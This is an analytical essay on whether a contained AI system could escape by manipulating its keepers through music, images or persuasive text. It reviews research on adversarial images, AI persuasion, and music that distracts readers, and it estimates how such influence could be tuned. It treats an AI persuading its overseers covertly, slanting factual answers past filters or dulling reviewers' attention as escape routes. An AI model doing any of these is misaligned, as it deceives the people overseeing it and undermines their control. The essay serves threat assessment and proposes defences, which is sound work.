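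The method needed a lot of access to the animal. The researchers implanted electrodes in each monkey's brain, recorded its responses to more than 10,000 photographs, fitted a computer model to those responses overnight and showed the altered pictures the next day. They controlled about ten recording sites at a time, in a region of roughly 10 million neurons. They measured only brain activity and left the effect on behaviour for future work. They described using such pictures to change people's mental states as speculative.

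A contained system would have no electrode recordings from its keepers' brains, so it would have to rely on a general model of human vision. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) applied a related method to computer models of the human brain areas that respond to faces, bodies and scenes. The changes to the images were too faint for people to notice, but the paper describes the effect of such targeted noise on real brain responses as unknown.

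### What pictures do to feelings

Ordinary photographs can change people's feelings. Psychologists have used a standard collection, the International Affective Picture System, for decades. Viewers rate each picture for valence and arousal, usually on nine-point scales. *Associative Emotional Learning in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2026) selected the 22 pictures at each end of the valence scale, and the two groups averaged 1.55 and 8.09. That gap is more than 80% of the scale, compared with about 17% between happy and sad piano music in Wu's experiment.

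The comparison favors pictures, because these are the most extreme from a collection of more than a thousand, while Wu's music was a plain computer rendering. Some viewers may also have rated how unpleasant a picture's subject was instead of how unpleasant it made them feel. Even so, a photograph of a terrible injury almost certainly upsets people. Researchers have started using AI to generate pictures meant to evoke specific emotions. *Visual Affect Analysis* (2026) uses a library of 480 such images, designed to evoke 12 emotions, including awe, disgust and fear.

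A contained system might try to design pictures that affect the brain more strongly than any existing photograph. Chen, Jamison and colleagues (2025) tried something close to this in *NeuroVolve*, targeting the amygdala, a region deep in the brain that is involved in emotion. They built a model to predict how strongly a picture would activate the amygdala, using brain scans of eight people who had each looked at thousands of photographs. They then took 65 photographs with a predicted effect near zero and used software to transform them so that the prediction rose as far as possible. For comparison, they used the model to select the 65 photographs with the highest predicted activation from a collection of 72,000.

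Six new people looked at all the pictures in a scanner. The optimised pictures activated the amygdala more than the neutral photographs did, but no more than the best ordinary photographs (p = 0.870, so any difference could easily be chance). Pictures optimised to reduce activity didn't do so reliably, although ordinary photographs picked for that purpose did. The results mostly reflected what psychologists already knew, that the amygdala responds to faces with strong expressions. Chen's team suggest that models of individual people could do better. But more amygdala activity doesn't necessarily mean that the viewer feels more strongly, and it certainly doesn't amount to a decision.

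*MindPilot* (2026) repeatedly generated pictures for ten people and used each person's ratings of how they felt to choose what to show next. Over ten steps, average pleasantness rose from 0.45 to 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1. The gain was modest and depended on people telling the system how they felt.

In *Regressor-Guided Image Editing Shifts Emotion and Disengagement Timing in Social Media*, Gebhardt, Willardt and colleagues (2025) studied how pictures affect feelings and, through them, behaviour. They wanted to help people spend less time online by making pictures less emotional. They trained a network on 20,460 rated images to predict valence and arousal, then used it to guide three kinds of editing. The first adjusted properties such as contrast and colour, and the second changed the picture's visual style. The third partly regenerated the picture and could change its content, for example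 by making a person look older or adding clothes.

The colour and style edits moved pictures furthest towards the calm, neutral target as measured by the network, but the 56 people who rated the pictures reacted differently. Content edits made a slightly unpleasant set of pictures more pleasant (d = 1.51), bringing it close to neutral. Colour edits had no detectable effect on pleasantness, and style edits slightly reduced it, the opposite of what the researchers wanted. Removing all the colour lowered arousal (d = 0.68) at least as much as any of the more sophisticated methods.

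Changing what a picture shows therefore had a large effect on viewers, while changing its surface had little, even though the network had predicted otherwise. This suggests that a system would have difficulty hiding an emotional effect in an innocent-looking landscape, which is fairly reassuring for its keepers, since they can see what a picture shows.

The researchers put the content edits into a social media feed and tested them on 182 people. Each person saw original, grey or edited pictures, and after 30 seconds could switch to a second feed at any time. The edits made no detectable difference to how people said they felt or how long they stayed. Among those who switched, people with edited or grey pictures switched sooner, but slightly more people in those groups stayed until the end, so this doesn't show that the edits drove anyone away. The researchers asked about feelings only once,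 after the first feed, and may have missed a brief change. Still, an edit with a d of 1.51 in one experiment had no visible effect on behaviour in another, which suggests that a change in how a picture feels is a poor guide to what its viewers will do.

### Is a hypnotic pattern possible?

A hypnotic pattern would have to make most people who saw it do something in particular. No picture in these experiments came close to doing this. Flashing light can make people ill regardless of their judgement, but it affects only a small minority and doesn't make them obedient. Gaziv's altered photographs worked on most viewers, but only changed which animal they named.

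People's choice of an animal name is also unusually easy to influence, because it has no consequences for them, breaks no rule, and is limited to answers the experimenter has already listed. When Veerabadran's participants chose the more cat-like of two pictures, the question had already made them think of cats. A keeper looking at the same picture on an office wall would have no reason to think of cats, let alone to open a network connection.

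A mistake in perception could matter more if a keeper were using the picture as evidence, for example to decide whether a photograph of a machine part shows a crack. Moving that judgement by five percentage points could be dangerous. But if the system made the photograph, it could leave out the crack, which would deceive the keeper far more reliably than faint noise. Adversarial changes would be more useful if the keeper could compare the picture with an original and might notice an outright forgery. Even then, misleading the keeper about a machine part would be ordinary deception rather than hypnosis.

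There is reason not to rule the idea out completely. Before 2018, the common view was that adversarial images had no effect on people, but by 2023 researchers were changing 90% of viewers' answers. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo regard their results as a lower bound, because their networks are imperfect models of human vision and a better model might produce stronger effects. The experiments also tested only a narrow range of effects. Elsayed's team speculated that altering a politician's photograph could make the person look more or less trustworthy, but they didn't test it. This would be more useful to a manipulator than making a cat look like a dog, and it seems more plausible than a pattern that gives orders.

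The macaque study also provides evidence against a universal pattern. Before altering any photographs, the researchers used their model to test whether a single fixed pattern, laid over any picture, could push the chosen brain cells in the chosen direction. The model predicted no net effect. The changes that worked had to be computed separately for each photograph and each target, using recordings from the monkey being tested.

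## Whether music and images persuade more than text alone

A contained system that answers questions in writing can already influence its keepers. Letting it also produce music and images adds to the danger only if they make a message more convincing or do something that writing can't. Researchers can test the first possibility by giving people the same message in different forms.

### The same message as video and as text

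*The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text* (Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues, 2021) tested 72 video clips on 7,609 Americans. Two-thirds were professional political adverts on subjects such as healthcare and the minimum wage, and the rest were popular YouTube clips about Covid-19. For each message, participants watched the clip, read a transcript that also described the important visual details, or saw nothing. They then rated how much they agreed with the message's main claim.

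The team reported the results in standard deviations. These convert roughly into percentage points if we assume that half of the participants would agree with a claim anyway and that opinions follow a bell curve. A shift of d standard deviations then raises agreement from 50% to Φ(d), so a shift of 0.08 adds 3.2 points.

| Gain in percentage points | Political adverts | Covid-19 clips |
|---|---|---|
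| Agreement, transcript instead of nothing | 2.8 | 5.6 |
| Agreement, video instead of transcript | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Belief that the event happened, video instead of transcript | 10.3 | 11.0 |

People who watched Bernie Sanders call for free public college were much more likely to believe he had said it than people who read the transcript, but only slightly more likely to agree with him.

The transcript and the video gave people the same information, so the gain in the middle row came from something else, such as faces, voices, editing or music. That gain is about as large as the effect of the words, and it is the closest thing here to a measurement of influence by means other than information. But Wittenberg and colleagues couldn't tell which features of the videos caused it, so the music's share is unknown.

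The real advantage of video could be smaller than this, because transcripts are dull to read and someone trying to persuade in writing would write an article instead. It could also be larger, because the participants had to look at whatever they were given, whereas people on social media may stop for a video and scroll past a paragraph. According to MIT's *Analyzing pathways to persuasion*, Wittenberg later investigated whether video's real strength is capturing and holding attention. Music may help with that too. In the experiments reported in *Music to the individual consumer’s ears*, people watched skippable online adverts for longer when the music suited their taste, though the music had less effect on what they thought of the product.

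Attention matters much less with keepers, whose job is to look at everything the system produces.

### Pictures, videos and voices made by AI

*Let's Get Reel* (2026) tests whether AI-made video helps researchers who study opinions on foreign policy. Participants got a scenario as an AI-generated video, a long text with AI-generated images, a long plain text or a short text. The video did about as well as the long plain text at stirring feelings and changing policy preferences, and marginally worse than the text with images, although the researchers had expected it to do best. All three did better than the short text, so the amount of detail seems to have mattered more than the medium.

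False news stories have given mixed results. In *Beyond textual disinformation*, Hameleers and van der Meer (2026) gave 982 Americans made-up news articles. One story claimed that a missile had brought down flight MH370, and the other that the presidents of Russia and Ukraine had agreed a peace deal. The articles came as text, with an AI-generated picture, or with real video footage taken out of context. For the MH370 story, the medium made no difference. For the peace deal, people found the video more credible than the text, but rarely found the AI pictures more credible than either. People's emotions didn't differ between media for either story. That is a little surprising, given how strongly some photographs affect people, but a photograph of a missile is much less extreme than the extreme pictures that psychologists use. The experiment took place in December 2023, when AI-generated pictures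 were cruder.

In two earlier experiments with 874 and 733 participants, *How persuasive are political cheapfakes disseminated via social media?* (Hameleers, van der Meer and Vliegenthart, 2025) found that deceptively edited videos were no more credible than false text or false images.

There is much less evidence on voices. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) reports that AI persuaders changed people's views more than conversations on neutral topics did, both when typed and when spoken. But only 24 people took part in the spoken version, and they could read a transcript as they talked, so the experiment can't show whether a voice persuades more than text alone.

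*Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* reports that people could tell real speeches from fabricated ones more easily in video than in a transcript, presumably because faking a face and a voice leaves more room for mistakes. The difference may shrink as fakes improve.

PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes a 2021 experiment with more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands. Some of the Americans watched a video altered to make Nancy Pelosi sound sympathetic to the people who had stormed the US Capitol. The fake videos damaged politicians' reputations even among viewers who realised they were fake. The experiment compared the fakes with genuine speeches, not with written lies, so a written lie might have done the same damage.

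The International Panel on the Information Environment, a scientific consortium, also concluded that the most immediate persuasive risk from generative AI comes from text. It drew on 24 randomised trials with more than 33,000 participants, according to Tech Policy Press' *A policy playbook to inoculate the public against AI text falsehoods*.

### How well AI persuades in plain text

The largest experiments on AI persuasion used nothing but typed words. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. The participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after. (A point here is therefore a point on that scale, averaged over everyone, and not one person in a hundred changing sides.)

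A fixed 200-word message written by GPT-4o moved people by about 7 points. A conversation with GPT-4o moved people 2.9 points more than the message did, and at least a third of the conversation's effect remained a month later. With the larger model GPT-4.5, a conversation moved people 3.6 points more than a message did.

The researchers also told the models to try different strategies. Models told to provide facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Storytelling was less persuasive than facts, and appealing to people's moral values was less persuasive than the plain instruction. Each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. The changes that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

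In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) set newer models against 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight hours preparing and could win cash prizes. The AI still beat them by 4.6 points. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54.

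The researchers then made the AI write as briefly and as slowly as a person. Its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and its lead over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared. So the amount of information in text seems to affect how persuasive it is. But inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people mostly couldn't tell them apart.

These effects fade. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9.

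*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared typed conversation with video more directly. One group of Americans watched a campaign-style video of 30 to 60 seconds in favour of letting illegal immigrants pay the same lower college fees as state residents. Their support was 13.5 percentage points higher than that of people who saw an unrelated video. Among people who chatted with an AI, the gain was 20.3 points. For opposition to a higher minimum wage, the gains were 5.9 points from a video and 13.6 from a chat, though the video figure is an estimate carried over from an earlier experiment.

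This doesn't prove that text is a better medium than video, because the AI typed 614 words in a typical conversation, far more than anyone can say in a minute, and could answer objections. But a contained system that can chat with its keepers has the same advantages. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* also reports larger effects than video adverts usually have, in experiments around three national elections. Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs* puts the effects at about ten points in Canada and Poland but little more than two in the United States, where most voters had presumably made up their minds about Donald Trump.

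### From opinions to actions, and from open to hidden persuasion

Keepers matter because of what they do, and changing someone's opinion about the minimum wage is different from getting them to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A short typed conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

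In the second experiment, the researchers compared eight strategies. Giving information about the issue was among the best for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures, at 16.2 points. A mixture of all the strategies got the most signatures, at 23.7 points, and stirring up emotion also worked. The conditions that changed opinions most weren't the ones that produced the most signatures (r = 0.05 in the first experiment, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 none).

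This makes a role for music more plausible than the research on opinions does. If people can be moved to act without learning anything, a song that teaches them nothing isn't necessarily at a disadvantage. The extra signatures also came mainly from people who already sympathised with the cause, and music in the earlier experiments likewise seemed to encourage acts that people were already considering. However, the AI got those signatures without music.

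In all these experiments, the AI argued its case openly. Keepers who read a long argument for connecting the system to the internet would recognize it as an attempt to persuade them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested persuasion that had to stay hidden in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026). They built a general-purpose chatbot and gave it to 3,160 American voters. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

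The hidden campaign moved support for a monthly payment of $1,500 by 1 percentage point, which could easily be chance. The open conversation moved it by 21. On the researchers' full three-question measure, the effects were 0.034 and 0.36 standard deviations. (The conversion used above for video would turn 0.36 into only 14 points, which shows how rough it is.)

The hidden campaign failed largely because the chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up its subject. The researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage relevant conversations, but the subject still never came up for 40% of the users. A contained system could have more chances to persuade its keepers, since they may ask it about its own safety every day.

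In another part of the same project, the researchers made sure the subject came up by paying people to discuss social media with a chatbot that either praised it or gave a balanced view. Those who heard the praise became more favourable towards social media by 0.168 standard deviations, or about 7 points by the rough conversion, and more than half of the effect remained three weeks later.

Knowing that a message comes from an AI doesn't seem to make people much harder to persuade. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found no evidence that a label made political messages less convincing. Someone whose job is to distrust the AI might react differently from a survey participant.

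### Music behind spoken words

Music could also help by changing how people listen to an argument. Ziv, whose compliance experiments used "Suavemente", had earlier tested this with Hoftman and Geyer. In three studies, people heard invented radio adverts that promoted various kinds of cheating, with or without background music. According to their summary, quoted in *What can help persuade people to do unethical things?* (2011), music made people remember less of the adverts' content. When the music was cheerful, people were also less aware that the message was unethical and more willing to accept the product.

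The music may have distracted listeners from what was wrong with the advert, or it may have put them in a good mood that made them judge the product more generously. The drop in recall favours the first explanation, but both could be true.

If the first is right, music should help bad arguments and hurt good ones. An AI that persuades by presenting many facts needs people to take them in, so it would lose some of its advantage if a tune made listeners forget half of them. An advert for cheating has no good arguments for music to weaken. A contained system would therefore gain most from music when a careful reader would reject its arguments.

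Another experiment on radio adverts suggests that music can help people act on opinions they already hold. Ludwig Van's *Music in a major mode may get consumers to act* (2022) reports on work by Liu, Abolhasani and Hang, who made adverts for an electric car and a reusable coffee mug. People often approve of green products without buying them. Music in a major key, at more than 72 beats a minute, reduced the gap between approving and buying by 40% to 50%. If 60% of people approved of the mug and 20% would buy it, that would mean 16 to 20 more buyers in every hundred people. But the researchers had made up both products, so the result is weaker evidence than real purchases would be.

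### Lyrics, repetition and political songs

A song can also carry a message in its lyrics. The psychologist Tobias Greitemeyer tested whether songs with kind or helpful lyrics make listeners behave better. Kniffin and colleagues summarise his work as showing that music improved people's behaviour in several tests, including one where they decided how much money to share with someone else. The British Psychological Society's digest gives Michael Jackson's "Heal the World" as an example of a song whose positive lyrics can reduce aggression.

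It's hard to know how much of this is due to the lyrics. Songs with different lyrics usually have different tunes too, and "Heal the World" would probably sound gentle to someone who spoke no English. Researchers could separate the effects of words and tune by setting different words to the same melody. The difference matters to keepers because reading the lyrics lets them check the words but not the tune.

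Songs also repeat lines, and repetition makes claims feel truer. In 1977, the psychologists Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino had students rate the truth of plausible trivia statements in three sessions, two weeks apart. The students gave higher ratings to statements they had seen before, whether true or false. The usual explanation is that familiar statements are easier to process, and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth. Wittenberg and colleagues suggest that ease of processing may also be why people believe video more readily than text.

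A chorus is an efficient way to repeat a sentence to a listener, and advertisers use jingles because people remember them. This doesn't contradict Ziv's result, because music behind a voice competes with the words, while a jingle gives the words a tune and rhythm that help people recall them. But "the system is safe" would look just as odd in a lyric sheet as in a report, and the system could repeat a claim in its written answers, where each repetition would look more natural.

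In 1993 and 1994, the Rwandan radio station RTLM mixed popular music, including Simon Bikindi's songs about Hutu solidarity, with talk that urged listeners to kill Tutsi. In a 2014 study, the economist David Yanagizawa-Drott compared villages that could receive the station with villages where hills blocked the signal. He estimated that the broadcasts accounted for about 10% of participation in the genocide, or about 51,000 perpetrators.

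His estimate covers everything the station broadcast, so it can't separate the effect of the songs from that of the talk. The music may have attracted listeners, and the announcers told them what to do. An international tribunal convicted Bikindi of incitement in 2008 for what he had said through a loudspeaker on a vehicle, not for his songs.

Political campaigns still spend heavily on adverts, even though typed conversation may persuade people better, probably because adverts reach more voters. Most voters won't spend a quarter of an hour arguing with a chatbot. Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, describes research that put the cost of persuading one voter at $48 to $75 with a chatbot and $100 with traditional methods, but found the traditional methods easier to scale up. A contained system's keepers already talk to it as part of their job, so it doesn't have this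 problem reaching them.

### Should keepers worry about the text first?

The case for worrying about text first is strong. In the experiments that held the message constant, switching from text to video raised agreement by about 3 or 4 percentage points, and sometimes not at all. An open conversation in plain text moved people by 10 to 20 points. The system can also use text to specify the act it is trying to bring about, which it can't do with a melody. Keepers who study the system's songs for hidden influence but chat with it freely are neglecting the larger risk.

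The best objection is that keepers can read the text and filter out open persuasion. That would remove the method behind the largest effects, and the remaining text might be no more persuasive than music. This is partly right, but a filter would have trouble recognising persuasion that consists of facts. An honest answer to a safety question and a slanted one can both contain 30 specific claims. To tell them apart, somebody has to check whether the claims are true and whether the system has left anything out.

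That checking is also where music could do the most harm. Suppose ten of a system's written answers are misleading, and a keeper working in silence catches nine of them. If background music made the keeper slightless attentive and they caught only eight, twice as many misleading answers would get through. An experimenter who asked the keeper how persuasive the music was would find no effect, because the music wouldn't be arguing for anything.

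Nobody seems to have tested this on people checking an AI's work. Ziv's listeners weren't told to look for anything wrong in the adverts, and a keeper looking for errors may be harder to distract. A fairly simple experiment could test this by having people look for planted errors in a set of reports, reading half in silence and half with music playing.

Even if the effect were large, the music would be dangerous only because it could make misleading text harder to notice. Better checks on the text would reduce both the risk from the text itself and the added risk from the music. Keepers can also avoid most of the added risk by turning the music off while they read.

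## Whether a contained system could tune its music or images to its audience

People composed or chose nearly all the music in the experiments so far, and most of it was the same for every listener. An AI system might have a stronger effect if it adjusted its songs and pictures to its audience. Human musicians already do this. For example, a songwriter who sees people drift to the bar during the third verse of a new song will probably cut that verse. Musicians have made such adjustments for centuries, so existing music already contains much of what moves people, and a machine would have to improve on that.

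The process is the same for a songwriter and a machine:

1. Make several versions of a piece.
2. Play them to people and observe the reactions.
3. Estimate which version had the most effect.
4. Change that version and start again.

Tuning music or images to an audience requires a feedback loop, in which a system sees how people reacted to one output and uses that to make the next. An AI system could write and revise much faster than a songwriter, perhaps producing a thousand versions of a chorus overnight. But containment leaves it with only a few listeners, and it learns how they reacted only if they tell it or their later requests reveal it.

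### How many listeners a test needs

Suppose 50% of listeners agree to a request after hearing one song and 55% after another. In small groups, luck easily hides a gap of that size. If n people hear each song and a share p of them typically agree, the measured gap varies from one experiment to the next with a standard deviation of

√(2p(1 − p) / n)

For an 80% chance of detecting a real gap δ at the usual threshold for statistical significance, δ has to be about 2.8 times that standard deviation. Solving for n gives

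n ≈ 16p(1 − p) / δ²

In this case, that's 16 × 0.25 / 0.0025, or 1,600 listeners for each song. A music service with a million listeners could test more than 600 songs at once.

Three keepers can't replace 3,200 listeners, though each keeper can make many decisions. If each handled ten relevant requests a day, they would need 107 working days, or about five months, to compare the two songs. By then they would be tired of both songs, which would change the result.

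However, the system could keep whichever song has done better so far, without being sure it is the better one. After two days, with 30 decisions for each song, it would pick the better one about 65% of the time, compared with 50% if it chose at random. That would raise the keepers' rate of agreement by an average of 0.75 percentage points. So a small audience makes tuning very slow but not impossible.

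Rare acts are much harder to tune for. For the keeper who gives in to one forbidden request in 1,000 without music and 2.9 in 1,000 with it, detecting the difference would take roughly 8,600 requests under each condition. The keeper would give in more than 30 times across both conditions, so if a single lapse is enough to release the system, it would be out long before the experiment ended.

A system would therefore have to tune for something easier to measure, such as mood. If listeners rate the music on a scale, each version needs about 16/d² listeners, where d is the standardized difference between versions. The difference between Wu's happy and sad piano pieces, a d of about 1.4, needs about eight, but any competent composer can already tell those pieces apart without a test. Improving a song that already works means looking for small gains, and a d of 0.2 needs 400 listeners per version.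 Even then, the system would have tuned the song to change how people feel, which often has little effect on what they do.

Pictures are quicker to test than songs. At ten seconds each, a keeper could rate 360 pictures in an hour, but only 20 three-minute songs. Those ratings would give a contained system feedback it could use to tune later pictures. The MindPilot experiment, which made pictures gradually more pleasant for ten viewers, relied on ratings of this kind.

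### Predicting reactions instead of observing them

A system could also skip the testing if its training data already showed how people react. That data may include music reviews, sales charts, listeners' comments and decades of research on which sounds make people sad. Chalmers raised this problem of information leaking into a contained system.

In the research by Juslin's team and others, models explained 39% of the variation in an average listener's feelings and less than 5% in an individual's, which gives a rough idea of how far such knowledge would go. Suppose a system composes a million songs and picks the one with the strongest predicted effect. If the predictions follow a bell curve, that song's prediction will be about 4.8 standard deviations above average. Its real effect will usually be smaller, because part of a very high prediction is error. On average, it will be

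√R² × 4.8

standard deviations above the mean, where R² is the share of the variation that the model explains. For a large audience, that's √0.39 × 4.8, or about 3.0, a level that only one song in 700 or so would reach. For one particular keeper, it's √0.05 × 4.8, or about 1.1, which one song in seven would reach. The keeper could do about as well by listening to seven songs and choosing a favourite.

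A very capable system might predict individual reactions far better than those researchers did. But a model is least reliable for songs unlike any it has learned from, and a search for extreme effects leads to such songs. Similarly, Gebhardt's network misjudged which picture edits would change people's feelings.

*A chill brain-music interface for enhancing music chills with personalized playlists* (Kondoh, Etani and colleagues, 2025) tested whether software could predict which music a particular person would enjoy. Each participant rated six songs, and the software used the sound of those songs to rank 7,225 hits by how much that person would probably enjoy them. Among 20 people, a playlist from the top of the ranking produced an average of 9.5 chills and one from the bottom produced 6.25, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

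### What the system could learn about one keeper

People's own choices were a much better guide. Before making the playlists, Kondoh and colleagues had 24 people listen to three songs that had given them chills in the past, and three that another participant had chosen for the same reason. They had an average of 20.7 chills with their own songs and 6.7 with the other person's. They rated their pleasure at 86 out of 100 for their own songs and 57 for the others.

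So a keeper who mentions a few favourite songs may tell the system more than it could learn from years of musicology. It's less clear how the system could use that information. The software had picked the top playlist partly because its songs resembled the listener's favourites, yet six of those songs produced only about half as many chills as three actual favourites. A song that resembles a favourite evidently doesn't reproduce most of its effect, perhaps because the listener's memories are tied to the original. The system could ask the keepers to play the original, but it couldn't alter that recording.

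A system can also target a listener's memories. Sakakibara, Kusutomi and colleagues (2025), in *A Nostalgia Brain-Music Interface for enhancing nostalgia, well-being, and memory vividness*, built a system that chose old pop songs for 33 younger and older people and updated its choices every 20 seconds using their brain activity. The songs it ranked as most nostalgic for a listener produced more nostalgia and well-being than those it ranked lowest. But Jin (2026) points out in *Artificial intelligence-generated and algorithmically personalized music interventions* that the comparison was with the least suitable songs available. The result shows that the system could distinguish good choices from bad ones, but not that it could beat an ordinary well-chosen playlist.

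Music chosen to suit a listener's taste can also have the wrong effect. *Conventional and Algorithmic Music Listening before Radiotherapy Treatment* reports a pilot trial with 60 breast cancer patients. A third heard music composed by an algorithm, a third heard playlists of music they liked, and the rest heard no music. Anxiety at first got worse in the group that heard music they liked. It improved with the algorithm's music, but it generally improved without music too. A system that knew only the patients' taste would have chosen their favourite songs, which may be the wrong music for someone waiting for radiotherapy.

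### Music that follows the brain or body

A sensor could show a system how a listener is reacting without the listener saying anything. Ehrlich, Agres and colleagues (2019) describe how to build such a system in *A closed-loop, music-based brain-computer interface for emotion mediation*. Their program composes chamber music and has two controls, one for valence and one for arousal. Higher arousal makes the music faster, busier and louder. Higher valence raises the pitch and moves the harmony towards brighter scales.

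To set up the loop, the researchers played each listener happy, neutral and sad samples for about three minutes while a 14-sensor headset recorded an EEG (the brain's electrical activity, measured at the scalp). Software learned to tell the happy and sad EEG recordings apart. It then judged the listener's state every half second and set the music controls to match. Five people tried the complete loop, and the early results suggested that they could change the music by making themselves feel happy or sad.

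That program follows the listener's mood. To push the mood somewhere, a system also needs a target. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MindMelody*, use a simple rule for this:

next aim = current state + α × (target − current state)

where α is a number up to 1 that sets the size of each step. If the target for pleasantness is 0.8, the listener is at 0.4 and α is 0.5, the system composes music meant to bring the listener to 0.6. Then it measures again.

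MindMelody raised pleasantness by 0.22, compared with 0.18 for a playlist chosen by people and 0.10 for AI music made from text instructions alone. Listeners also rated it slightly more helpful than the playlist (4.18 versus 4.01 out of 5). The paper doesn't state how many people took part. It used EEG both to steer the music and to measure the improvement, and a system set up this way can learn to raise the reading without making the listener feel better.

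The same problem affects the study of chills. Kondoh and colleagues made another version of the top playlist, in which an in-ear EEG sensor updated the choice of songs as people listened. The sensor's reading of pleasure was higher with the updates. But people reported 10.5 chills with the updates and 9.5 without, and their pleasure ratings were 69 and 60. Neither difference was statistically significant. The software had learned to recognize pleasure by comparing people's own songs with somebody else's, so it may partly have been detecting familiarity.

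Some brain signals hardly follow mood. *A Minimalist Brain–Computer Musical Interface for Real-Time Emotion-Driven Sonification* (Monroy-D'Croz, Ramirez-Melendez and Cespedes-Guevara, 2026) used a common EEG measure that compares activity at the left and right of the forehead. The researchers asked 22 people to make themselves feel happy or sad in 16 trials each. The intended emotion explained only 0.40% of the variation in the signal. Perhaps some participants failed to feel what they were asked to, but a system that adjusted its music to that signal would mostly be reacting to noise.

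Jin reviewed 21 studies of personalised or AI-generated music that measured the brain, the body or behaviour. The median study had 22 participants. Eight used a comparison that could separate the algorithm's effect from that of simply hearing music, and the results favoured the algorithm in all eight. The one closest to what a manipulative system would do tested software that composed music in response to the emotions it read from 20 people's EEGs. The software produced the intended emotions more effectively with the readings than without them.

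All eight studies reported positive results, but nobody has replicated any specific finding, and Jin rates the certainty of the evidence as very low. None of the studies measured what participants expected, although people who put on a headset and learn that a computer is composing music from their brain waves have good reason to expect an effect. The largest study, with 500 students over 12 weeks, reported that the personalised programme reduced stress 25% more than a version that wasn't personalised, but the programme had several other components that could explain the gain.

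In many of these experiments, the listener is also trying to help, because the usual aim is neurofeedback, in which people learn to control their own brain activity by hearing or seeing a signal that reflects it. *Music in the loop* (Sayal, Direito and colleagues, 2025) reviews 15 such studies and describes an exception that matters more for keepers. Fedotchev made the loudness of classical music follow a brain rhythm associated with relaxation, without telling the listeners. The rhythm became significantly stronger only when this loop was on, so a loop may not need the listener's cooperation. But people did better on psychological tests after sessions both with and without the loop.

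Sayal and colleagues also describe an experiment that the University of Zurich team published in 2024, in which pianists adjusted their playing to the activity of a listener's amygdala. The adjustments significantly influenced the listeners' emotional responses. However, the researchers compared these performances with recordings of the same pieces, and a live performance differs from a recording in more than its use of feedback.

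Keepers could prevent this kind of tuning by not giving a contained system a scanner or headset, but a wristband is easier to overlook. In *AI-driven music intervention based on five-tone theory for anxiety*, software read 40 anxious students' heart rhythms and sweating from wristbands. Every 30 seconds, it slowed or simplified the music if they seemed tense. The students became calmer, but there was no control group, and sitting for 20 minutes with any quiet music might have had the same effect. A keeper's smartwatch could supply similar data if somebody connected it to the system.

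### Knowing that an AI composed the music

The keepers would know that the system composed the songs, which might weaken the effect, though most people can't identify AI music by ear. *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications* (Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri, 2026) cites a Deezer and Ipsos survey of 9,000 people in which 97% couldn't distinguish AI music from human music.

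In their own experiment, 152 people heard two calm and two upbeat instrumentals. For each pair, a producer at the music company Myndstream composed one piece and Suno, an AI music generator, made the other from the same brief. Listeners were slightly more likely to prefer the AI pieces (51% to 43%), but they more often thought the human pieces conveyed the intended emotion better (59% to 34%). With only four pieces, these results may reflect the particular tunes more than a general difference between human and AI music. One of the two researchers also works for Myndstream.

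The labels had a clearer effect. When the calm pieces had correct labels, 41% of people preferred the AI one. When the labels were swapped, so that the AI piece appeared to be human-made, 72% preferred it. In a group that saw no labels, 34 people preferred the calm AI piece, and 32 of them thought a person had written it.

In *Perception of AI-Generated Music*, Stammer, Strauss and Knees (2025) found a smaller effect with many more pieces. They had 178 people rate excerpts from a set of 76, all made by AI. People who knew the music was made by AI rated how much they liked it at 2.88 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.18 for people who had been told the excerpts were film soundtracks. The soundtrack group also reported stronger emotions, at 29 out of 100 compared with 23.

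After Stammer and colleagues allowed for people's attitudes to AI and other personal differences, the gap in liking was no longer statistically significant. But it had shrunk only from 0.30 to 0.21, so the label may well have had a modest effect. The choice of generator mattered more, since excerpts from Suno scored 0.59 higher than those from Stable Audio. Both experiments used generators from 2024, and a system in late 2026 could probably compose better music.

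People who disliked AI also tended to like the music less, by a few tenths of a point on a five-point scale. The keepers of a system they consider dangerous would presumably react similarly. Since liking a song has a lot to do with its effect, their suspicion should offer some protection, but the difference is too small to rely on much.

### Is there much stronger music to find?

These studies compare AI systems with ordinary playlists and composers. A far more capable system might find music or images with much stronger effects than anything people have made. One reason to take this seriously is that people have heard almost none of the possible tunes. If a tune has 32 notes, each chosen from the 12 in the Western scale, there are 12³² possible tunes, or about 3 × 10³⁴, not counting differences in rhythm or instrument.

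Animals can respond more strongly to artificial stimuli than to natural ones. The biologist Niko Tinbergen described oystercatchers that tried to sit on a giant model egg instead of their own. Nothing in the birds' past had prepared them for an egg that size, so their preference for larger eggs had no sensible upper limit. Human responses to voices or rhythm might lack similar limits.

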